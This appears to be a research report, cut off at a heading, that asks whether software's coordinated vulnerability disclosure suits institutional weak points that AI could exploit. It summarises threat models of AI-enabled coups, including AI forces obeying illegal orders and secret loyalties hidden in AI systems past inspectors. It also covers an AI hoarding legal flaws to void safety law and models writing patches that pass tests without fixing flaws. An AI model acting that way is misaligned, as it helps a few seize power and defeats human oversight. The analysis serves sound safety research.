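# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for institutional vulnerabilities to AI

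## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and what is an institutional vulnerability to AI?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them a limited time to do so, and then publishes the flaw. Many people still use the older name, responsible disclosure. The practice exists because publishing a flaw helps both the people who want to fix it and the people who want to exploit it.

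Constitutions, armies and companies also have weak points, some of which could let a few people take power that the institution's rules exist to deny them. Advanced AI may make that easier, either by finding loopholes or by doing the work of people who would have refused to help. Anyone who notices such a weakness can keep quiet, publish it, or tell somebody who can act on it, much like someone who finds a flaw in a program. Software security's answer is coordinated disclosure. Whether it also suits institutions depends on how similar the two situations are, so it helps to look first at an ordinary software case.

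### One flaw, from discovery to publication

On 8 July 2024, researchers at the security company ESET found a way around Secure Boot, a feature that stops a computer from starting up with unapproved software. It checks each start-up program against lists of trusted and forbidden signatures. Microsoft signs start-up programs for other companies, and most computers trust its signature. One program Microsoft had signed, which was part of several system-recovery products, loaded another file without these checks. An attacker with administrator rights could use the program to run malicious code before the operating system started.

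ESET was the finder, meaning the person, group or AI system that discovers a weakness. Seven companies sold products containing the program. On 9 July, ESET wrote to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University rather than contacting each company separately. CERT/CC has handled such reports since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. It acted as coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and owners and settles the timing of publication. CERT/CC agreed to help on 23 July, and publication was planned for 21 October, ninety days later. Those who knew of the flaw would not publish it during this period, which security researchers call an embargo.

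CERT/CC had reached the affected companies by 5 August, and on 20 August the companies sent ESET a patch to review. The patch closed the original hole but introduced another with the same root cause. A second patch followed on 28 August.

That would have been enough for many flaws, but here an attacker could still copy the old program onto any machine that trusted Microsoft's signature, even one that had never had the recovery software installed. Only Microsoft could prevent this, by putting the old program on the forbidden list. In disclosure, an owner is anyone who can repair a weakness, and a repair is a change that removes it. This flaw therefore had eight owners, and the repair needed all of them. In September, ESET and Microsoft agreed to postpone publication to 14 January 2025. Microsoft revoked the program that day, 189 days after the first report. Two days later ESET, which had seen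 no sign of real attacks, published its account.

A repair protects only those who install it, so CERT/CC has a separate word, "deployer", for whoever must put a repair into use. According to Vijay Sarvepalli's public CERT/CC note on the Secure Boot flaw, the Linux company Red Hat received notice on 30 July 2024. Red Hat shipped none of the vulnerable programs, but administrators of Red Hat systems would have to install the new forbidden list.

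The delay can be long even when one developer can make the repair alone. Zero Day Initiative's *7-Zip ZIP File Parsing Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows that a flaw in 7-Zip, a free file-compression program, was reported to its developer on 2 May 2025. He released a repaired version on 5 July, but the details were not published until 7 October. Tom's Hardware's *New 7-Zip high-severity vulnerabilities expose systems to remote attackers* noted that anyone who had not updated since early summer had been exposed for months. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes finders' reports to vendors, credited the discovery to a researcher working with an AI tool.

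### How telling the owner first became the norm

Someone who finds a flaw can tell no one, tell everyone at once, or tell the owner first. If the finder tells no one, the flaw goes unrepaired and stays hidden from attackers only until one of them finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. Publishing the flaw immediately alerts users and attackers at the same time. Telling the owner first gives the owner a head start on repairing it, which helps only if the owner acts.

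In the early 1990s, details of software flaws circulated mostly among small groups of experts. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list that became a centre of the "full disclosure" movement. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, set out the movement's case against reporting flaws privately. The person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, and attackers had sometimes held a working exploit for months or years before the vendor heard of the problem. In a number of cases, exploits also surfaced between the report and the patch. Rauch concluded that users were better off knowing about an unpatched flaw than being exposed to it without knowing.

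Critics replied that publication helped attackers and that overworked administrators could not keep up with the number of disclosures. Rauch conceded that dangerous code would reach irresponsible people, but he doubted that secrecy would have produced less harm. He cited a recently published flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines vulnerable but led to relatively few attacks. This single case, chosen by a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, is weak evidence, and his argument about rediscovery has held up better.

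The two camps were closer than their argument suggested. Bugtraq encouraged its contributors to notify vendors before posting, and vendors began to respond. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* credits the full-disclosure movement with the public pressure that made vendors repair flaws. *Wearing Many Hats* traces how hackers used open publication to establish themselves as trustworthy professionals. Weld Pond, of the hacker group L0pht, explained in ZDNet's *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that Microsoft and Lotus had lately fixed the flaws he reported within two weeks, so it now made sense to tell the vendor first. He added that researchers who did not intend to publish got a very different response. By his account, private reporting worked because the vendor knew that publication would follow, and it might not work at all without that threat.

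A disclosure deadline turns the threat of publication into a rule by setting a fixed date for it. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that, from 9 October of that year, it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline but allows earlier or later publication when attackers are already using the flaw, when the threat is especially serious or trivial, or when the fix requires changing an established standard.

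Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline after its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Under that earlier arrangement, many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Vendors have met the 90-day deadline in the great majority of cases. Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement, in which the vendor sets the date. Most others also apply it to policies with deadlines, and this broader sense is the relevant one for the comparison with institutions.

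The name dates from July 2010, when Microsoft adopted it in place of "responsible disclosure", hoping to end a quarrel with supporters of full disclosure (*Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2010). International standards now describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how a vendor should receive reports and disclose flaws to users, and ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers how it should investigate the reports and repair the flaws in between.

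Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that from February 2027 Project Zero would publish 60 days after a report, and from January 2028, 30 days after. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the AI company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both give the same reason: if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so flaws stay secret for less time than they used to.

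### Weaknesses in institutions

An institutional vulnerability is a feature of an institution's rules or practice that lets a person or small group gain or keep power that the institution was meant to deny them. Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 contained a famous one. Article 48 let the president issue emergency decrees and let the parliament, the Reichstag, cancel them. Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag. Either article might look reasonable alone, but together they let the president override the Reichstag's check on his power. In July 1930, after the Reichstag voted to cancel a decree, President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree.

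*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a hypothetical vulnerability in an army. During a confrontation with a rival state, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, who is commander-in-chief, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

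The study's example for a company is an AI developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but management overrules them, arguing that these would hurt productivity. An executive can now order lawful work that a human engineer might have refused to do, including work that prepares for a later seizure of power.

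A study by the research organisation Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a few people use advanced AI to take control of a state or organisation illegitimately.

One example is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders, and this has always limited what rulers can do. AI systems that replace these people might not refuse. Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to make their systems follow the law. But leaders have both the authority and the motive to push for loyal systems, and emergencies reduce scrutiny. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law requires.

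Another example is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. An army might eventually buy the resulting systems. Inspectors could miss the loyalty if their own AI tools were weaker than the developer's, or if the developer denied them access to the training data. In April 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily have slipped it into a prominent system unnoticed. Forethought was concerned about what automated AI research would later make possible.

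The last danger is exclusive access to powerful AI. If everyone had systems that were superhuman at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, rivals could keep each other in check. But rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier, and security rules may restrict each developer's strongest systems to a handful of people. Those people could use the systems to plan a takeover and to bring about the other two dangers, for instance by hiding a loyalty in an AI system so well that outsiders can't detect it.

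This argument relies on scenarios and assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published it. The historical evidence is firmer. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Likewise, someone who controlled a modest fraction of an automated force might be able to carry out a coup without the rest.

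### Flaws that AI finds and safeguards that AI removes

Anyone could read the Weimar articles, but it took work to see what they did in combination, and AI makes that kind of work easier. Forethought expects a leader with exclusive access to AI to use it for, among other things, finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. Software gives some idea of the scale. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, found with its Claude models. Law is messier than code, and a loophole only works if courts and officials go along with it. Still, old legal texts surely contain flaws that nobody has had the patience to look for. The most abrupt of these are called legal zero-days, which are previously unnoticed flaws in law that cause serious disruption as soon as they are discovered and are slow to correct.

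Other safeguards fail even though their text has no flaw. A constitution may not mention that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, that electoral commission staff would report an order to falsify a count, or that workers could strike against a usurper, because its drafters could assume that humans would do these jobs. A shortage of officials can also protect people, since it often keeps governments from fully using their legal powers. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents.

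Software has lost a safeguard in this way too. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to install it. Anyone who takes a patch apart can find the flaw it fixes, but this used to be slow work, which protected users who hadn't yet installed the patch. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, and the new policy drops the wait.

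The difference matters because coordinated disclosure is a way of managing secrets. If an AI system finds an unnoticed gap in a constitution, an embargo might give legislators time to close it. But people already know that soldiers can disobey orders, so keeping quiet about what happens when machines replace them would protect no one, and would delay the debate that ought to take place before a government buys the machines. The repair also differs, because a legislature can correct a faulty clause, but where a safeguard depended on people's consciences, someone has to write a new rule, such as Forethought's proposal that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

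Some weaknesses belong to both kinds. For example, a rule might make the head of state commander-in-chief without specifying who decides whether an order is lawful. This ambiguity may do little harm while officers can decide for themselves, but it becomes dangerous when robots carry out the orders instead.

### Three objections

The Secure Boot case went well under conditions that may not hold for institutions. CERT/CC could identify the companies that had to act, and each could change its own product or list. An institution has no single owner who can repair it that way. A constitutional amendment, for example, may need a large majority in parliament, the consent of regional governments or a referendum, and the person who receives the private report may control none of these.

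Repairs to institutions can also take years. The recovery-software companies had a first patch six weeks after ESET's report, and the whole process took about six months, including the postponement. A deadline of 90 days, let alone 30, could pass before a legislature had scheduled a hearing. The finder would then have to choose between publishing an unfixed weakness and keeping it secret for years, while better AI systems make it more likely that someone else will find it.

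The most serious objection is that the owner may be the attacker. The companies in the Secure Boot case had nothing obvious to gain from leaving the hole open. Forethought sees the greatest danger in heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers, who often have the power to make the repair. Each may be a conflicted owner, someone who could gain by exploiting the weakness they are asked to repair. A private report would show such a person where the weakness lies, and an embargo would keep the news from everyone who might object. Forethought partly answers this objection by arguing that powerful people have reason to agree on safeguards now, while they do not know which of them will get the chance to seize power. That reason weakens once one of them learns from a report that they have the chance.

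## Why does coordinated disclosure work for software, and is it still working?

A software company pays to fix a flaw, but its customers bear most of the losses if an attacker finds it before it's fixed. Repairs take engineers away from building new features, and a flaw that nobody outside the company knows about costs the company nothing for the moment. So even a well-meaning company tends to delay repairs longer than its customers would like.

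Once a flaw is public, more attackers can use it and customers know whom to blame. A company facing a 90-day disclosure deadline therefore has a reason to fix the flaw before then. Until publication, the embargo keeps the flaw from attackers who haven't found it themselves.

The finder normally publishes the flaw even if the owner patches it in time. Users then learn why they should install the patch, and other designers learn what to avoid, a benefit that Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) stress in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. But a slow owner acts because the finder might otherwise publish before a patch exists.

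### What a deadline does to the owner's choice

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, turned this reasoning into an economic model. A vendor chooses the day τ on which it releases a patch. A "social planner", standing in for a body such as CERT/CC, chooses the day T on which the flaw becomes public. Let C(τ) be the cost of producing the patch, which is lower if the vendor can take its time. Let L(τ, T) be the customers' losses from attacks, which grow with every day they lack a patch and grow faster after publication. In outline, the vendor tries to minimise

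C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

where λ is the share of its customers' losses that the vendor itself feels, for instance through lost sales. Society as a whole would want to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T). Since λ is usually less than one, the vendor waits too long. The planner can't order it to hurry, but can bring T forward, which raises the cost of delay for the vendor as well as for its customers.

Setting T to zero would leave customers exposed to every attacker while the vendor wrote the patch, so the planner has to balance pressure on the vendor against that exposure. In some cases the vendor releases its patch on the day of publication. A longer protected period does not always lead to a better patch, which weakens a common argument for giving vendors more time. The planner should also publish sooner if some users can protect themselves without a patch, say by switching off a feature, although earlier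 publication can hurt users who can't.

In the model, deadlines stop working when λ is zero, because the vendor then leaves its customers' losses out of its calculation and no choice of T changes the result.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was already public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

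This is good evidence that publication speeds up repair, though it doesn't come from a randomized experiment and the data are from the early 2000s. It also measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mostly by making vendors expect publication.

One later study seems to point the other way. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, and found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. However, the study looked at corporate networks, so it mostly concerns the companies that install patches. A deadline puts pressure on the company that writes the patch, but does little to help, for example, a hospital with two overworked administrators and a few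 hundred old machines to install it.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero keeps the largest public record of how disclosure deadlines work in practice. By 29 July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them before users had a patch, so owners met the deadline 95.5% of the time.

That figure includes fixes made during a grace period of up to 14 days, which the team has allowed since February 2015 if a patch is nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, owners repaired 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The remaining 60 missed the extended deadline.

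Vendors had good reason to take the disclosure deadline seriously. Google had granted longer extensions for only 10 of 2,103 reports, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in processor chips. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's reply.

It is harder to tell how much of the record is due to the deadline. Vendors made repairs much faster than when the same researchers let them set the date. Project Zero also cites one vendor whose responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. But few finders have Google's reputation or resources. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have handled its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline. Some of the gain therefore came from its reports being handled ahead of others, and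 would shrink if every finder set a deadline.

In July 2025 Project Zero began trialling a new step at the start of its process (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the names of the owner and the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The main reason was what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker, for example, may fix its driver long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. With early notice, phone makers know that a fix may be coming, and everyone else can see how long the owner has had.

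In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The trial has also exposed late repairs at Google. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports from that year whose flaws were still unrepaired after the deadline. Five concerned Android or Pixel, both Google products. Vendors had closed another 57 reports. Only three of those had taken more than 90 days, but 21 had taken more than 60 and 38 more than 30. Vendors work to the deadline they have, so they might repair flaws faster under a shorter one. At the 2026 pace, though, two-thirds of these 57 repairs would miss the 30-day limit that Project Zero plans for 2028.

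The same page has a column for the date the first user's device received the fix, but the entry is "unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The right length for an embargo depends on how soon someone else is likely to rediscover the flaw. A slow repair would do little harm if nobody else would find the flaw for ten years, but if an attacker is likely to find it next week, 90 days of secrecy mainly leaves users unaware of the risk.

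Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's owners. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws within a year, and that an exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Their estimate was much higher, with between 15% and 20% of flaws having at least two independent finders within a year. For Android alone, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

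The samples probably explain much of the gap. People who collect exploits prefer flaws that will last, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular programs that many people were already searching for flaws. Even by their figures, most flaws would have stayed secret through a 90-day embargo. Some officials took low rediscovery rates as an argument for letting governments stockpile flaws.

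Those estimates describe a time when searching for flaws took a lot of skilled labour. AI models now do much of the searching, and people who use similar models on the same code tend to find similar flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) traced the duplicate reports his project receives to different people running the same tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed flaws in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) thought that others would probably have found and reported them anyway.

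Cheap models can do some of this work. Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes a test in which the security company Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had found with its Mythos model and gave the relevant code to eight much smaller models. All eight detected the most prominent flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system. As Jericho concedes, Aisle selected the faulty code first, and finding the same lines in a whole operating system is much harder. It is also not new for separate people to find the same flaw. At least six people or teams independently found one Windows flaw in 2009.

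None of this gives a rate to compare with the 2017 estimates. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September 2026 to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings, so the count doesn't measure discoveries by outsiders. VulnCheck had a better clue in June, when it noticed several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else may have found those first, although the developers may also have come across them during ordinary work.

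### More reports than owners can handle

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding flaws was the slowest part of the process. In 2026, AI models found flaws faster than people could check them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report.

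The next bottleneck is the owners, who have to fix the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to their maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs. Only 15 of the fixes were new since early September.

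The count makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard and found that only 217 of the dashboard's 629 patched flaws carry the ledger's "fixed" label. If all 629 are counted, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its products.

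On 22 May, an earlier copy of the dashboard showed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). In a little over five months, the patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Many of those reports were also recent. According to VulnCheck, 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, and a maintainer who received a report in October was not late by November. Some of the 3,225 reports sent without independent review are false alarms that will never need a patch. The ledger is good evidence that the queue is growing, but it is too early to tell from it how many owners will miss their deadlines.

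The curl project shows the queue of reports an owner can face. In 2025 its maintainers were receiving fabricated reports describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for flaws. The reports then improved, which made them harder to handle, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense in minutes but may need hours or days to assess a polished and technically correct report. By late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*. Of the first 34 reports that curl published from Anthropic's November batch, 19 turned out not to be vulnerabilities, six were confirmed as minor and nine were awaiting a decision.

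Stenberg adds that once his team has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick. The project lacks people who can judge whether a report matters. A deadline works when a software owner has engineers but would rather use them for something else. It can't give curl more people to assess reports, and the project's maintainers were already close to exhaustion. An earlier deadline would mostly mean that more flaws were published before anyone had looked at them.

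### The embargo on Dirty Frag

Embargoes have also become harder to keep. In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and reported it privately to the kernel's security team. An embargo on the flaw, which became known as Dirty Frag, was meant to give the many companies that package and distribute Linux time to prepare.

Linux developers work in public, however, and a repair for the flaw went into the public code without being labelled as a security fix. By Jericho's account, the security researcher Brad Spengler posted a link to the change without comment, which his followers know usually means a vulnerability. Another researcher, _SiCk, worked out what the change repaired without any inside knowledge, wrote a working exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Kim saw that the embargo had failed and released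 the technical details and his own exploit.

The repair for Dirty Frag revealed the vulnerability, so nobody had to search for it to rediscover it. The same risk exists whenever an owner drafts a repair in public. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of participants. If each has a 2% chance of leaking, an embargo fails about 4% of the time with two participants and about a third of the time with twenty. Real leaks are less regular, but there have been many. Jericho lists several from before AI, including a 2023 case in which one company published its notice eight days early. Partly for this reason, Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with third parties. However, the Secure Boot embargo held for six months with eight owners, which were companies that could prepare their patches in private.

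Jericho concludes that embargoes among many vendors are no longer realistic. Project Zero and Anthropic have chosen to shorten theirs. Curl has dropped them for flaws of low or medium severity, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Since 26 October 2026, anyone who finds such a flaw has to report it on the project's public page, while high and critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years have fallen below "high", so curl now handles most reports publicly.

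Stenberg's main reason was workload. Only a small security team can handle private reports, while anyone can help with a public one. Public reporting makes sense for minor flaws, since attackers gain little from reading about them and the team has more time for dangerous ones. It would be a bad choice for a flaw that let strangers take over millions of machines.

### Is the practice failing or adapting?

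The pessimistic case is that flaws have become easier to find while repair still depends on people. If finders cut their deadlines to 30 days as the queues of unrepaired flaws grow, more flaws will become public before anyone has repaired them, but keeping the longer deadlines will give more attackers time to find the flaws first.

AI may eventually write the repairs as well, but the results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious and complex flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added checks that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. The study deliberately picked hard cases, and newer models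 have since replaced the spring 2026 models it used. It still suggests that an owner who relies on automatic patches needs someone to check them.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks individual owners and finders can't manage this alone. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she calls for governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams to coordinate patching nationally and internationally.

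Some software owners also seem to be adjusting, especially those with money. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic sells the models involved, so it has an interest in reporting such gains, but it makes sense that firms with large engineering teams would cope better than volunteers.

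Finders are also changing their habits. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced regular free scans for projects that ask for them, so at least some maintainers choose to receive the reports. This may help less than it sounds, since curl's maintainers had asked for their scan and still had to sort through 45 findings. Verifying flaws before reporting them probably helps more. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies each flaw first. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and owners have repaired 80% of them. The numbers are his own and the scale is tiny, but that rate is far higher than Anthropic's 12%.

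Anthropic's ledger is another adaptation. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the code, but once the report is public, anyone can check that it produces the same code. This lets a finder prove what it knew by a given date without revealing the flaw.

The surge in flaws found by AI has not so far led to a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. This is only partly reassuring, because the data may miss attackers who use a flaw quietly, and most of Anthropic's findings are not yet public. The surge may also be partly temporary, because models are finding mistakes that built up over decades, but nobody knows how many are left.

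Telling the owner first still seems to work when the report is serious and well checked and the owner has staff. Most of the fixes on Project Zero's 2026 list arrived on time. Long embargoes are becoming harder to sustain, as is the assumption that every flaw deserves one.

### Six conditions for success

Coordinated disclosure has done best where most or all of the following hold.

1. The flaw has an identifiable owner. A finder needs to know whom to tell, and a deadline needs someone to bind. If there are several owners, a coordinator can bring them together, as CERT/CC did for Secure Boot, but each extra owner makes delays and leaks more likely.

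2. A repair exists and is cheap. Curl's maintainers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have understood it. Where the repair means redesigning hardware, as with Spectre and Meltdown, even Project Zero has given more time.

3. The repair reaches the people at risk quickly. In the economic model in *Network Security*, the disclosure that comes with an update helps attackers to work out the flaw. The slower the distribution, the more users this exposes.

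4. The owner wants the flaw gone. Most vendors gain nothing from an attack on their customers and need only a push. In the terms of Arora, Telang and Xu, λ is small but positive. A conflicted owner would have a negative λ.

5. Publication can embarrass or harm the owner. Vendors' share prices tend to fall when a flaw in their products becomes public, and fall further if no patch is ready. An owner with no customers to lose and no reputation to protect can simply let the deadline pass.

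6. Someone else is likely to find the flaw, so silence protects little. In the model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. AI has made searching cheaper, which strengthens the case for publishing and shortens the time an owner can safely have.

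## Who is the owner, and what is the repair, in a constitution, an army or a company?

CERT/CC took less than a month to reach the companies that had to repair the Secure Boot flaw, and each then knew which program or list to change. A weakness in an institution is harder to assign, because several bodies may each have the power to repair part of it, and some may deny that there is anything to repair.

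The nearest equivalents of the software roles look roughly like this:

| Role | Software | Constitution | Army | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Researcher or AI system | Scholar, official, citizen or AI system | Officer, contractor or outside tester | Employee, investor or outside critic |
| Owner | Vendor | Legislature, courts, executive, sometimes voters | AI developer, defence department, legislature | Directors, holders of special votes, sometimes a state official |
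| Coordinator | CERT/CC or similar | No obvious one | No obvious one | No obvious one |
| Repair | Patch | Amendment, statute, court ruling or change of practice | Retraining, contract terms, directive or statute | New charter, new trust terms or internal rule |
| Deployer | Whoever installs the patch | Officials and judges who apply the new rule | Commanders and their units | Managers and staff |

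A court, an auditor or a regulator can do part of a coordinator's job, but none of them normally takes a confidential report from a stranger and sets a date for publishing it. The owner's row is a bigger problem, because its entries are not interchangeable.

### Constitutions have several part-owners

Suppose a law professor notices that two clauses of a constitution, read together, let a president avoid a vote that the drafters clearly meant to require. Parliament may be able to close the gap with an ordinary statute. If not, someone has to amend the text, which can take a supermajority and in some countries a referendum. A court could interpret the clauses to close the gap, but judges usually have to wait for someone to bring a case, so a private letter to a judge achieves little. The president could promise not to use the gap, which is the quickest repair but also the weakest, because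 this president or the next one can abandon the promise.

Reporting the gap privately to a legislature is difficult too. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, one shared with a hundred legislators gets out about 87% of the time. Even if nobody leaks it, the repair will reveal the gap. The public code change for Dirty Frag let an outsider work out the flaw, but by then a repair existed. Legislators debate a bill before they pass it, so anyone who reads the bill can see the gap while it is still open. A court does somewhat better because a single ruling can reveal a gap and close it on the same day, although the hearing beforehand is usually public.

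### Legal zero-days and the Australian parliament

In software, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the owner has had any time to repair it. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, carried the idea over to law and set five criteria for a legal zero-day:

1. It is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect at once, without needing a lawsuit, a long legal process or an official's discretionary decision.
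3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute or executive order does not count.
4. It seriously impairs the government, a regulator or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right, and no simple administrative correction will do.

Their main example is the Australian dual-citizenship crisis of 2017. Since 1901, section 44(i) of Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from sitting in parliament. But dual citizenship depends partly on the laws of other countries, some of which pass citizenship down to people who never asked for it. Several members of parliament turned out to be dual citizens. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and lawyers had reason to question decisions that ineligible ministers had made. Sadler and Sherburn say the disruption lasted about 18 months.

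They think the case meets all five criteria. The second is debatable, because it took a High Court ruling in October 2017 to settle that the Deputy Prime Minister and four other politicians had been ineligible. But members began resigning in July, before any court hearing, so the discovery did have an immediate effect.

It is hard to say who could have repaired this flaw. Changing section 44 takes a referendum, and the text still stands. Parties and candidates instead learned to check for foreign citizenship before an election, which a software engineer would call a workaround.

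An embargo in Australia would also have prolonged the harm. Private notice could have given future candidates time to give up their other citizenships, but the sitting members had been ineligible when they won their seats, and renouncing a citizenship afterwards could not change that. Secrecy would have left them voting on laws they had no right to vote on, whereas with the Secure Boot flaw it protected users while the companies worked on a fix.

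Nobody used section 44 to seize power, so it was not an institutional vulnerability in its own right. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI system or its operator might save up such flaws and use several together to void part of an AI safety law, or to tie up a regulator when the government needed to act quickly. They also think many flaws remain, because people keep finding them despite having little time and working within narrow specialisms. In 2013, for instance, New Zealand discovered that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments. A few examples can't show how common such flaws are, but there are probably more than a few, because nobody tests a legal system the way programmers test code.

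### A 2025 test of whether AI can find them

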